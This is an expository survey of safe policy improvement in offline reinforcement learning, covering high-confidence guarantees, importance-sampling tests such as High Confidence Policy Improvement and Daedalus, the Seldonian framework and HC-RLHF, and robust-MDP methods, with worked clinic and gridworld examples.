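# Safe policy improvement: replacing a logging policy with high-confidence guarantees

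## Improving a policy from its own logs

Safe policy improvement is a problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns to make sequences of decisions from existing records without trying out actions itself. The records come from a system that already follows some policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The algorithm uses these records to compute a new policy that is guaranteed, with a stated probability, to perform at most a stated amount worse than the old one.

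Medical treatment is the usual motivating case. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) considers a sometimes fatal disease that doctors already treat according to some policy. Their past cases might point to a better policy, but nobody would let an algorithm assign treatments at random to find one. The same difficulty arises with an industrial controller that engineers have tuned, where every hour of operation adds to the log but a bad experiment can ruin a batch or damage the plant. A simulator may not exist or may miss details that matter in the real application, as *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) points out. Mistakes can also last. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions software on many separate devices that nobody can patch quickly, and crop management, where the outcome of a decision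 may take years to appear.

### The model and the logs

Most work on the problem models the system as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), rewards R(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the treatment case, a state might be a patient's condition, an action a drug and dose, and a reward some measure of recovery. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives each action a probability π(a|s) in each state.

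The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. The performance ρ(π, M) is the expected return of policy π in model M from the initial state. The methods also need an upper bound V_max on the absolute value of the return. If every reward is at most R_max in absolute value, R_max/(1 − γ) is always a valid bound, though a particular problem often permits a much smaller one.

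When the model is known, standard methods can compute the best policy. Policy iteration, which recurs throughout this literature, computes the value of each action in each state under the current policy (the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state). It then switches to the highest-valued action in every state and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

In the offline problem the transition probabilities are unknown. What the analyst has is a set of trajectories, each a sequence of states, actions and rewards that the old policy produced. This old policy is the logging policy; papers call it the baseline or the behaviour policy and write it π_b. The count N(s,a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s in the logs, and N(s,a,s′) is the number of those times that state s′ followed. Dividing one by the other gives an estimate of each transition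 probability:

P̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

The estimated model, M̂, is the MDP whose transition probabilities are these frequencies. It is also called the maximum-likelihood MDP. Laroche and colleagues also estimate the rewards, by averaging the observed ones, while some later authors assume the reward function is known.

All of this assumes that the system stays the same between logging and deployment. Thomas gives the examples of a robot wearing out and bacteria becoming resistant to a drug after the hospital has collected its records. In the second case, the logs would make the drug look more effective than it now is, and no statistical analysis of the old records would reveal the change.

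### The guarantee

With π_new for the new policy and M for the true model, the requirement is

Pr( ρ(π_new, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The admissible loss ζ is how much worse than the logging policy the new policy may perform, and the failure probability δ is how often the method may exceed that loss. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the condition in this form and remark that ζ is slack, so a method can meet the condition without improving anything. A method that always returns the logging policy also meets it. The usefulness of a method therefore depends on how much it improves on the logging policy, and from how few records, while meeting the condition.

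"Safe" in this literature means "not much worse than before". Thomas calls a new treatment policy safe if there is a high-confidence guarantee that it does no worse than the policy doctors already follow. This guarantee is about average outcomes, so a new policy can meet it even if some patients do worse than they would have under the old one, provided that others do better.

The condition also does not exclude accidents. If a plant has three accidents a year under its present controller, a new controller with three a year can pass. If the reward measures only output, accidents might even become more frequent while measured performance rises. Galesloot and colleagues make the same criticism of the method of Laroche and colleagues, which keeps to the logging policy wherever data are scarce. The method assumes that the logging policy is safe and gives no bound on the safety of the result. A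 different line of work, also called safe offline reinforcement learning, includes explicit safety requirements. For example, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, look for policies that maximise return while satisfying safety constraints. The two aims are compatible, but a method designed for one does not guarantee the other.

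### How the estimated model misleads

The obvious approach, deploying the best policy in the estimated model, can go wrong. In an invented example, a clinic has records of 1,000 patients with the same condition. Its doctors gave treatment A to 598 of them, B to 400 and C to only 2. The true recovery rates are 60% for A, 40% for B and 30% for C. If a recovery counts as a reward of 1, the logging policy's performance is 0.598 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.002 × 0.3, or about 0.52.

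With so many records for A and B, the estimated rates for those treatments are close to the true ones. But suppose both patients on C happened to recover. In the estimated model, C then cures everyone, so the best policy is to give C to every patient, with an estimated performance of 1. That policy's true performance is 0.3, far below the doctors'.

The probability of two recoveries on C is 0.3², or 9%. In the other 91% of cases, C looks worse than A, so the best policy in the estimated model gives A to everybody and performance rises to 0.6. The naive method therefore usually helps but occasionally does serious damage.

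Overestimation is a bigger problem when decisions come in sequence. The value of a state depends on the values of the states that may follow it, so one inflated estimate raises the apparent value of every route that leads there. According to *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), the general problem with offline learning is that the new policy may pick actions that the data barely cover, and the errors in their values then spread through the computation. More states also create more chances for error. In a system with 25 states, each with one action like C that the logs contain exactly twice, the chance that at least one of these actions shows two lucky outcomes is 1 − 0.91²⁵, about 90%.

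Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated environment of 25 states and 4 actions. Their logging policy took some actions so rarely that even large sets of logs contained certain state-action pairs only once or twice, and policies computed from the estimated model exploited what the researchers call "chimaeras". The naive method's average performance did not rise steadily with the size of the logs. This may be partly because the researchers gave actions absent from the logs the lowest possible value, so a rare action could mislead the computed policy only after it had appeared in the logs.

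### Repeated logs or a posterior over models

The Pr in the guarantee has two possible meanings, and the methods differ over which one they adopt.

On the frequentist reading, the true model is fixed and the logs are random, because the same system under the same logging policy could have produced other records. A method meets the condition if, whatever the true model, the probability that the logs lead it to a policy that falls short is at most δ. Thomas uses this reading and warns against a common mistake. Suppose an analyst computes from one set of records that a policy's performance is at least 0.8, with 95% confidence. This does not mean that the performance is at least 0.8 with probability 95%. The 95% describes the procedure that produced the bound, and for these particular records the claim is either true or false.

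A frequentist safety guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the times when it keeps the existing policy. The guarantee does not separately limit how often the proposed policies are bad. Thomas imagines an algorithm that proposes nothing with probability 1 − δ and otherwise proposes some policy. This algorithm meets his definition of safety even if every policy it proposes is bad, because it proposes one with probability only δ.

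The Bayesian reading treats the logs as fixed and the model as uncertain. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it on the logs to get a posterior. The condition must hold with probability 1 − δ under that posterior. Delage and Mannor proposed a criterion of this kind in 2010, and Laroche and colleagues start from it. The criterion maximises expected performance under the posterior, subject to a cap on the posterior probability of performing more than ζ worse than the logging policy.

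In the clinic example, the Bayesian and frequentist conditions can lead to opposite decisions. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a new policy fails if its performance is below about 0.42. Both patients on C have recovered, and the proposal is to give C to everyone. If the analyst began by treating every recovery rate for C between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior probability that the rate is below 0.42 is 0.42³, or about 7%. That is under 10%, so the change meets the Bayesian condition. The naive method does not meet the frequentist condition, which has to hold for every true rate. If the rate were 40%, both patients would recover in 16% of possible logs, and the naive method would fail in all of them, which exceeds the 10% limit.

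The Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior. With a Beta(1,3) prior, which expects a recovery rate of 25% for an untried treatment, the posterior probability of falling below 0.42 is about 35%, and the analyst would reject C. Frequentist methods need no prior, but without one they must guard against true models that an expert might consider absurd.

The bounds that Laroche and colleagues prove are better read as frequentist guarantees, although they describe them as Bayesian. They contrast them with the frequentist bounds that come from importance sampling, a technique that reweights logged outcomes to estimate how another policy would have done. But their proof uses no prior. It relies on concentration inequalities, which limit how far observed frequencies stray from true probabilities over repeated draws of the data.

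### Why experiments report two numbers

Researchers can learn very little about a method from one set of logs, since the outcome depends so much on which records the set happens to contain. They therefore run experiments on simulated systems whose true model they know. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of logs for their small test problems. For each set, they computed a policy with each method and calculated that policy's exact performance in the true model.

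Laroche and colleagues summarise their results by the mean and by the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The X%-CVaR is the average over the worst X% of runs, so with 100,000 runs the 1%-CVaR is the average of the worst thousand. In the clinic, the naive method has a mean performance of 0.91 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.3, about 0.57, which is above the doctors' 0.52, so anyone who looked only at the mean would deploy it. But its 1%-CVaR is 0.3. Laroche and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where the naive method improved on the logging policy on average but still produced catastrophic policies fairly often.

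With δ = 0.1, the formal guarantee allows a method to fail on one set of logs in ten and puts no limit on how badly it fails. The 1%-CVaR measures how severe those failures are, but it cannot replace the guarantee because it describes only simulated systems.

Laroche and colleagues rescale performance when the test problems vary in difficulty, so that the logging policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1. A negative score means the new policy performs worse than the logging policy.

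### The running example

The environment in which Laroche and colleagues saw the chimaeras is also the running example for comparing methods. It is a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner, must reach the top right one, and can move up, down, left or right. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 75%, in the opposite direction with probability 5%, and to each side with probability 10%. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run; everything else earns 0.

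| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | \|S\| | 25 |
| Number of actions | \|A\| | 4 |
| Discount factor | γ | 0.95 |
| Bound on the return | V_max | 1 |
| Admissible loss | ζ | 0.1 |
| Failure probability | δ | 0.1 |

A run can earn the reward only once, so V_max, the bound on the return, can be set to 1. The general formula R_max/(1 − γ) would give 20, and the difference matters a great deal in formulas that contain V_max².

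In this grid, the logging policy of Laroche and colleagues has a performance of 0.4 and the best policy has a performance of 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.95, these correspond to reaching the goal in about eighteen and ten steps, respectively. Allowing a loss of 0.1 is generous, since it is half the possible improvement. The guarantee would hold for a new policy with a performance of 0.3, as long as no more than one set of logs in ten led to a worse policy. The logs must supply estimates for 100 state-action pairs, and the analyst can't control how often each pair occurs because that depends on the logging policy.

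## Testing a candidate policy on held-out logs (2015)

One way to meet the guarantee is to test a new policy on records that were not used to produce it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm built around such a test. The user chooses a required performance ρ₋ and a failure probability δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy with performance below ρ₋ must be at most δ. If ρ₋ is the logging policy's performance minus ζ, this is the condition from the previous section.

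The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Choose one candidate policy using only the training set.
3. From the test set, compute a lower bound on the candidate's performance that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the existing policy stays in place.

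A candidate that performs below ρ₋ can pass the test only if the lower bound exceeds its true performance. The algorithm chooses the candidate without looking at the test set, so this happens with probability at most δ. The argument does not depend on how the algorithm found the candidate, so a poor search leads to more "No Solution Found" results, but the probability of deploying a bad policy stays at most δ.

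The split matters because the two lucky recoveries that made treatment C look best in the previous section would also count as evidence for it if the clinic tested C on the same records. Thomas and colleagues give an example with two policies. If an algorithm tests both on all the data and returns whichever passes, either test can go wrong, so the probability of an error can reach 2δ. That probability can be much higher in a search over thousands of policies.

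### Importance sampling

The test has to estimate the performance of a policy that nobody has run. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the logged trajectories. Under a policy π, a trajectory τ with states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T has probability

Pr(τ|π) = P(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_T|s_T)

Under the logging policy, the probability has the same form with π_b in place of π. The probabilities of the initial state and of the transitions are identical in the two expressions, so they cancel in the ratio:

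w(τ) = Pr(τ|π) / Pr(τ|π_b) = [π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] · … · [π(a_T|s_T)/π_b(a_T|s_T)]

This ratio is the importance weight. Multiplying each logged return R(τ) by its weight and averaging over the logging policy's trajectories gives

Σ Pr(τ|π_b) · w(τ) · R(τ) = Σ Pr(τ|π) · R(τ) = ρ(π, M)

Each weighted return is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance.

In the running example, suppose a logged trajectory reaches the goal on its tenth move, for a return of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. The logging policy gave each of the ten actions a probability of 0.5. The new policy would give eight of them a probability of 0.6 and the other two a probability of 0.4. The weight is (0.6/0.5)⁸ × (0.4/0.5)², about 2.75, and the weighted return is about 1.73. No policy in the grid can have a performance above 1, so this single weighted return is a very poor estimate, and only the average over many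 trajectories is useful.

The analyst needs to know the logging policy's action probabilities but does not need a model of the system. The method also works when the logs record only part of the state, provided the policies choose their actions using only what is recorded. If the new policy takes actions that the logging policy never takes, some trajectories are missing from the sum. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing terms can only make the estimate too low on average, which is the safe direction for a lower bound.

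### Exact and approximate bounds

Thomas and colleagues compare three ways of turning the weighted returns X₁, …, X_n into a lower bound on their mean.

The concentration inequality comes from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). It replaces every weighted return above a limit c by c. If Y_i = min(X_i, c), and s² is the sample variance of the Y_i, the bound is

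mean(Y) − √(2 ln(2/δ) · s²/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Clipping can only reduce a return, so a lower bound on the mean of the clipped returns is also a lower bound on the mean of the original ones. The last term grows with c, and without clipping the bound would have to allow for the largest possible weight, which may be in the millions. But a low c also cuts more off the returns that made the candidate look good. The algorithm uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and computes the bound from the rest.

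Student's t-test instead treats the sample mean as normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its standard error. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples, but no finite sample is guaranteed to be large enough.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap resamples the weighted returns with replacement 2,000 times, then takes a low percentile of the resampled means, adjusted for bias and skew. This assumes that the spread of the resampled means is similar to that of means computed from fresh data.

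| Method | Extra assumption | Guarantee | Errors in simulation, 5% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | none | exact | none in any trial |
| t-test | sample mean is normal | approximate | well below 5% in small samples, then close to 5% |
| BCa bootstrap | resampled means resemble fresh ones | approximate | about 5% at all sizes |

The last column comes from a test in which Thomas and colleagues drew between 20 and 2,000 values from a skewed distribution, over 100,000 trials. They chose it because weighted returns also have a long upper tail. A small sample from such a distribution usually misses the rare huge values, so its mean and any lower bound computed from it tend to be too low. This makes the t-test cautious in practice, but not guaranteed to be. When Thomas repeated the experiment in his thesis with a million trials and samples as small as five, the bootstrap's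 error rate was slightly above 5%.

The concentration inequality is exact but needs more data than the t-test to pass the same candidate. In the running example, δ is 0.1 and the required performance is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Suppose that the weighted returns average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 2, and that none exceeds the limit c = 10. With 1,000 test trajectories, the concentration inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.37 and the t-test gives 0.52, so the candidate passes both. With 500 trajectories, the bounds are about 0.24 and 0.49, so the candidate passes only the t-test.

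Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "safe" when it uses the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two methods. They argue that the semi-safe versions' extra assumption may be minor compared with the assumption, made by every version, that the real system is a stationary decision process.

### Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

Any offline learning method could supply the candidate policy, but Thomas and colleagues search for one that is likely to pass the test. For each policy in the search, their algorithm uses the training set and the size of the test set to predict the lower bound on performance that the test set will give. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated performance. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

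The performance estimate in this search divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights. It is biased, but it varies less from sample to sample than an estimate that divides by the number of trajectories. The bias doesn't weaken the guarantee because the final test doesn't use this estimate.

With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks certain to pass but then fails on the test set. A second version of the search therefore considers only mixtures of the initial policy π₀ with some other policy π, which follow π with probability α and π₀ otherwise. If α is 0.5 and π₀ gives an action a probability of 0.4, the mixture must give it a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly optimising a policy on part of the training set and scoring it on the rest.

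### Repeated improvement and the 2017 erratum

An organisation that deploys an improved policy may want to use the new logs to improve it again. Thomas and colleagues designed Daedalus, a version of their algorithm that repeats this process. In each round, Daedalus runs the policy with the highest predicted performance among those accepted so far. It adds a fifth of the new trajectories to the training set and the rest to the test set, then searches for a new candidate and tests it. When it accepts a candidate, it empties the test set.

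In any one round, the probability of accepting a bad policy is at most δ. The 2015 paper also gave a bound of min{1, 2δ} on the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds. This bound was wrong because it did not grow with k, although each additional test is another chance for error. Thomas (2017) corrected it to min{1, kδ} in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* and credited Dohyun P. Kim with finding the mistake.

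The corrected bound follows from Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. With δ = 0.1, the original bound was 20% for any number of rounds. The corrected bound reaches 50% after five rounds and 100% after ten, at which point it guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, or 65% after ten rounds. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the smaller bound still holds.

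A user who wants a total failure probability of 0.1 over ten rounds can run each test with δ = 0.01. This raises the ln(2/δ) term in the concentration inequality from 3.0 to 5.3, so each test needs about 1.8 times as many trajectories for the same precision. The repeated method is still usable with this correction, as long as the user fixes the number of rounds in advance.

A second problem affects Daedalus2, the version that Thomas and colleagues recommend. It keeps its test set after accepting a policy, so the test set grows with every round. But the old test trajectories have already influenced which policy ran next, and therefore the data that produced the next candidate, so the candidate is no longer independent of its test set. With the concentration inequality, Daedalus2 is strictly safe only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues consider the later bias small and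 expect the inequality's conservatism to outweigh it, but they do not prove this.

### Experiments

In all their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance, with no allowance for loss. The guarantee is relative to this estimate, so if the estimate is too low, a policy can pass while performing slightly worse than the initial one.

They ran the single-round algorithm on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. With 50 trajectories, the exact bound never led to a change of policy. With 900, it produced improvements, and 400 were enough when the search was restricted to mixtures. The t-test needed fewer trajectories than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 trajectories, all three led to an optimal policy.

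After 200 trajectories on mountain car, Daedalus2 reached an average normalised return between 0.7 and 0.86 with the two approximate bounds, compared with about 0.6 for a single round on the same amount of data. Each improved policy generates logs from a better region of policy space, which makes the next improvement easier to verify.

Thomas and colleagues also ran Daedalus2 on a four-by-four grid and on choosing advertisements for visitors to a web page, using data from a Fortune 20 company. The grid had deterministic moves, a reward of −1 per step and a limit of ten steps. The bounds ranked in the same order on both problems as before, and the bootstrap gave improvements from as few as 50 trajectories. On the grid, they also tested conservative policy iteration, an earlier algorithm that in theory improves steadily. That algorithm needed more than the 1,400 trajectories in their plot to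 make its first change to the policy.

The allowed error rate was 5%. Daedalus2 never accepted a bad policy on the grid or in the advertising problem, and it accepted one in under 0.6% of cases on mountain car. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten trials, and a method that failed 5% of the time would have a 60% chance of no failures in ten trials.

The figure of 50 trajectories is also a best case, since it relies on an approximate bound and a problem where large improvements were available. In another advertising experiment, Thomas used 100,000 trajectories to compute an exact 95% lower bound of 0.00447 on the new policy's click-through rate, just above the logging policy's observed rate of 0.00432. The new policy's actual rate was about 0.00496, 15% higher than the logging policy's.

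### Why long trajectories defeat the test

An importance weight is a product with one factor per step, so its variance can grow exponentially with trajectory length. Suppose the new policy always takes some preferred action, and the logging policy takes that action half the time. A logged trajectory of T steps has a weight of 2^T if it agrees with the new policy at every step, which happens with probability 1/2^T, and a weight of 0 otherwise. The average weight is 1 for every T, but the variance is 2^T − 1.

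For ten-step trajectories, about one in a thousand has a weight of 1,024, and the others have a weight of zero. At eighteen steps, roughly the length of the logging policy's trajectories in the running example, only one in 262,144 has a nonzero weight. A set of 5,000 logs would then usually contain no matching trajectory, so the estimated performance would be 0 and the algorithm would return "No Solution Found" however good the candidate was.

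Smaller policy changes only delay the growth in variance. If the logging policy chooses evenly between two actions and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, each step multiplies the mean square of the weight by 1.04. The weight's variance is about 0.5 after 10 steps, 50 after 100 and 2,500 after 200.

Thomas found this kind of skew even in a small grid, where 357,160 of 500,000 weighted returns fell in the lowest bar of the histogram. One remedy he studies is per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, so that later choices add no noise to early rewards. This helps when rewards arrive throughout a run. In the running example, the only reward comes on reaching the goal, after all the actions have been taken, so the per-decision weight is the same as the ordinary importance weight.

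Another remedy is to keep the new policy close to the old one, which the mixtures above do indirectly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does this directly by capping the ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the reference policy's. The cap, β, also limits the importance weights. The method starts from the reference policy and raises β as long as the weighted logs indicate that the expected loss stays below a tolerance α. At deployment, it samples actions from the new policy and rejects some of them so that the ratio never exceeds the cap.

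Their guarantee holds for finite samples, given a bounded loss and certain stability conditions. Unlike the guarantee of Thomas and colleagues, it limits the expected loss averaged over possible logs and has no separate failure probability δ, so a particular set of logs may still lead to a policy whose loss exceeds the tolerance. The cap also applies to one decision at a time. If it applied separately to each step of a long run of T steps, the weight for the whole run could still reach β^T.

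### From performance to other requirements

The same test works for any requirement that an analyst can estimate from held-out data. Thomas and others generalised it in 2019 as the Seldonian framework. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe its condition as

Pr( g(alg(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here alg(D) is the algorithm's output given the data D, and g is a user-defined measure of bad behaviour, where values above 0 are unacceptable. Setting g to ρ₋ minus the policy's performance gives High Confidence Policy Improvement. Other choices of g can express limits on harm or unfairness. The algorithm still splits the data, chooses a candidate, tests it, and returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails.

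The framework does not specify which bound the test uses, so whether the guarantee is exact depends on the bound chosen. It also defines "No Solution Found" as acceptable, even if the existing system is harmful. Chittepu and colleagues leave the practitioner to decide what to do in that case.

HC-RLHF applies the framework to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. The method learns one model that scores answers for helpfulness and another, the cost model, that scores them for harm. It then trains the language model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score, plus a margin for statistical error, below a threshold. The margin makes the trained model, called the candidate, more likely to pass a final test. In this test, the candidate answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test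 gives an upper bound on the average harm score. The method returns the candidate only if the bound is low enough.

HC-RLHF needs no importance weights because a language model can answer test prompts without anyone acting on the answers, whereas a hospital cannot try out a treatment policy this way. HC-RLHF also tests the candidate against a fixed harm threshold rather than against the model it would replace.

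Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns an unacceptable model with probability at most δ, assuming the average measured cost is normally distributed. With real data, the normal distribution is an approximation that improves as the test set grows. They note that Hoeffding's inequality would give a finite-sample guarantee if the costs are bounded. Both guarantees cover the average score from the cost model, so the test will miss any kind of harm that the cost model fails to detect. The test prompts must also resemble those that users will send later, which may not be true if some users look for ways around the safeguards.

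In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If its true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result is reasonable evidence for the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. At five harm thresholds, with one run at each, HC-RLHF stayed within all five limits, while an earlier method without the statistical margin exceeded the two strictest.

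### Single decisions

Problems with a single decision avoid the horizon problem because the weight has only one factor. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study whether to treat each patient or customer. Their algorithm finds the policies that look nearly optimal and abstains where they disagree with the best-looking one. To make a usable policy, it leaves those cases to the baseline.

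They repeat this for several settings that make abstaining more or less attractive, and test each resulting policy on held-out data. The test estimates the difference between the new policy and the baseline from the same records, so it needs no separate estimate of the baseline's performance. Wherever the two policies agree, their contributions cancel, so abstaining reduces the noise in the comparison. With k candidates, each test uses a failure probability of δ/k, as the corrected Daedalus bound requires.

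Sawarni and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound on how far the abstaining policy falls short of the best policy in the class. When each abstention earns a small bonus, the shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Their comparison with the baseline relies on a normal approximation, so it holds only asymptotically. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method kept its error rate at or below the allowed 5%. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the two variants of High Confidence Policy Improvement that they tried. With 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better.

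Splitting the data is a disadvantage when effects are small, because noise may decide which policy looks best on the training set, and the test set may be too small to confirm even a real improvement. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses all the data for both selection and testing. It adds random noise to the lower bounds when selecting a shortlist of policies, so that no single record can have much influence on the selection. This limits how much the selection can depend on the data, and the final test uses a stricter error level to correct for the remaining dependence. If no policy on the shortlist passes, the method returns the baseline.

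Cho and colleagues give a finite-sample version of their method and a less conservative asymptotic one. They evaluated both on a text-message campaign that aimed to keep more users without raising message costs too much, with about 13,000 test records and 2,949 possible policies. Their method detected acceptable policies up to 300% more often than data splitting or testing every policy at once. Problems like this one, with weak effects and many candidate policies, favour the method.

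*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule to language models that the user can query but not retrain. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. A larger N can make the chosen answer worse, because it gives the scoring model more chances to pick a bad answer that it overrates. In experiments on school mathematics problems, the scores kept rising with N, while accuracy sometimes peaked and then fell.

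The usual importance weight requires the probability that the language model gives each answer, which many providers do not reveal. Schweisthal and colleagues show that the answer's rank is enough. If a logged answer scores higher than a fraction F of the model's answers to the same prompt, and exact repeats are rare, its weight is close to N · F^(N−1). For N = 8, an answer that beats 90% of the others has a weight of about 3.8, while a median answer has a weight of about 0.06. The user can estimate F by drawing more answers from the model. The weight cannot exceed N, but at N = 256 the estimate can still be very noisy.

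The "no-harm" rule computes a lower bound on each candidate N's improvement over the unmodified model (N = 1). The bounds hold jointly, so the rule can use the same logs to choose N and to test it. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is positive. The chosen N is at least as good as the unmodified model with probability at least 1 − α − o(1), where α is the permitted error and o(1) vanishes as the number of records grows. The guarantee is asymptotic because the theorem does not give the size of the o(1) term for any particular number of records.

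In simulations with N = 256, 95% confidence intervals contained the true performance 94% of the time with the preferred estimator, which combines the weights with predicted rewards, and 89% of the time with the weights alone. On the mathematics problems, the no-harm rule chose a harmful N less often than a rule that takes the N with the highest estimated performance.

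## Planning against every model the data allow (2016)

A held-out test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole, so it may reject one that clearly improves twenty states because the logs contain little about the other five. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, sought a method that would change the logging policy where the logs are informative and keep it elsewhere. They estimate a model and bound its error at each state-action pair. The new policy must perform at least as well as the logging policy in every model within those bounds.

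### How wrong the estimated model can be

Petrik and colleagues measure the error at a state-action pair by the L1 distance, the sum of |P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)| over all next states s′. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no next state in common. The error function e(s,a) bounds it from above for all pairs at once with probability 1 − δ. The uncertainty set Ξ contains the models that stay within this bound at every pair.

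The limit comes from an inequality that Weissman and others published in 2003. If the logs contain N independent transitions from a pair, then

Pr( ‖P − P̂‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|S| − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2)

In an elementary proof, the factor 2^|S| comes from counting the sets of next states. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is twice the largest amount by which the frequency of landing in any set T exceeds its probability. This largest gap occurs when T contains every state whose frequency is too high. For a T chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent values, shows that the gap is ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−Nε²/2). But the T with the largest gap depends on the data, so the proof has to cover every T. Boole's inequality does this by adding up the probabilities for all 2^|S| sets except the empty set and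 the full set, which never show a gap.

Applying Boole's inequality again, to the |S||A| pairs, leaves each pair a failure probability of δ/(|S||A|). Solving for ε gives the error function:

e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · ln(|S||A|2^|S|/δ) )

In the running example, the logarithm is 24.2, and 17.3 of that comes from the factor 2^25. With 12 records or fewer, e(s,a) is above 2, so the limit excludes nothing. With 100 records, e(s,a) is 0.70, and with 1,000 it is 0.22.

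Much of this caution is unnecessary in the grid, because a move can lead to at most four squares but the bound allows for distributions over all 25. Wienhöft and colleagues point out that the exponent |S| overestimates the number of possible next states, and their 2023 method removes it. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) tightens the underlying inequality, with the largest gains when there are many possible outcomes.

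The error function also holds for every policy at once, although the analyst will deploy only one. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) shows how much larger this makes it. If the analyst knew in advance how the states rank by value, the only sets T that matter would be the best state, the best two states, and so on. There would be |S| of these instead of 2^|S|, and the logarithm in the running example would fall from 24.2 to 10.1. The ranking is usually unknown, so Petrik and Russell propose a Bayesian method that fits the uncertainty set to the value functions that arise during planning, with a guarantee that depends on a prior.

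### When the counts are random

Weissman's inequality applies to a number of draws fixed in advance, and Petrik and colleagues assume that the analyst draws N(s,a) samples from each state-action pair. Logs of trajectories don't satisfy this assumption. Suppose the logging policy always takes an action that leaves the agent where it is half the time and otherwise ends the run. If the action's count in a single run is 10, the agent stayed nine times and then the run ended. The estimated probability of staying is 0.9, whatever the true probability is.

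*Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the logs in two so that the number of transitions used for each state does not depend on their outcomes. The algorithm uses the first half to compute a cautious lower bound on how often each state occurs in the second half, then draws that many transitions for each state at random from the second half.

A cruder repair keeps all the data. The outcomes of each state-action pair form an independent sequence, and the logs contain the first N(s,a) of them. Applying the inequality to every possible count, up to the total number n of logged transitions, replaces δ with δ/n, which adds ln n to the logarithm. With a million transitions, the error function grows by about 25%. This larger error function extends the guarantee to ordinary logs, which the published proof does not cover.

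### Worst performance or worst difference

The established way to plan with an uncertainty set is to maximise worst-case performance, which makes the problem a robust MDP:

max over π of min over M in Ξ of ρ(π, M)

This is easy to compute because the limits on different pairs are independent. At each step of the usual computation, the algorithm moves e(s,a)/2 of the probability from each pair's best next states to the worst state, then picks the best action under these pessimistic probabilities.

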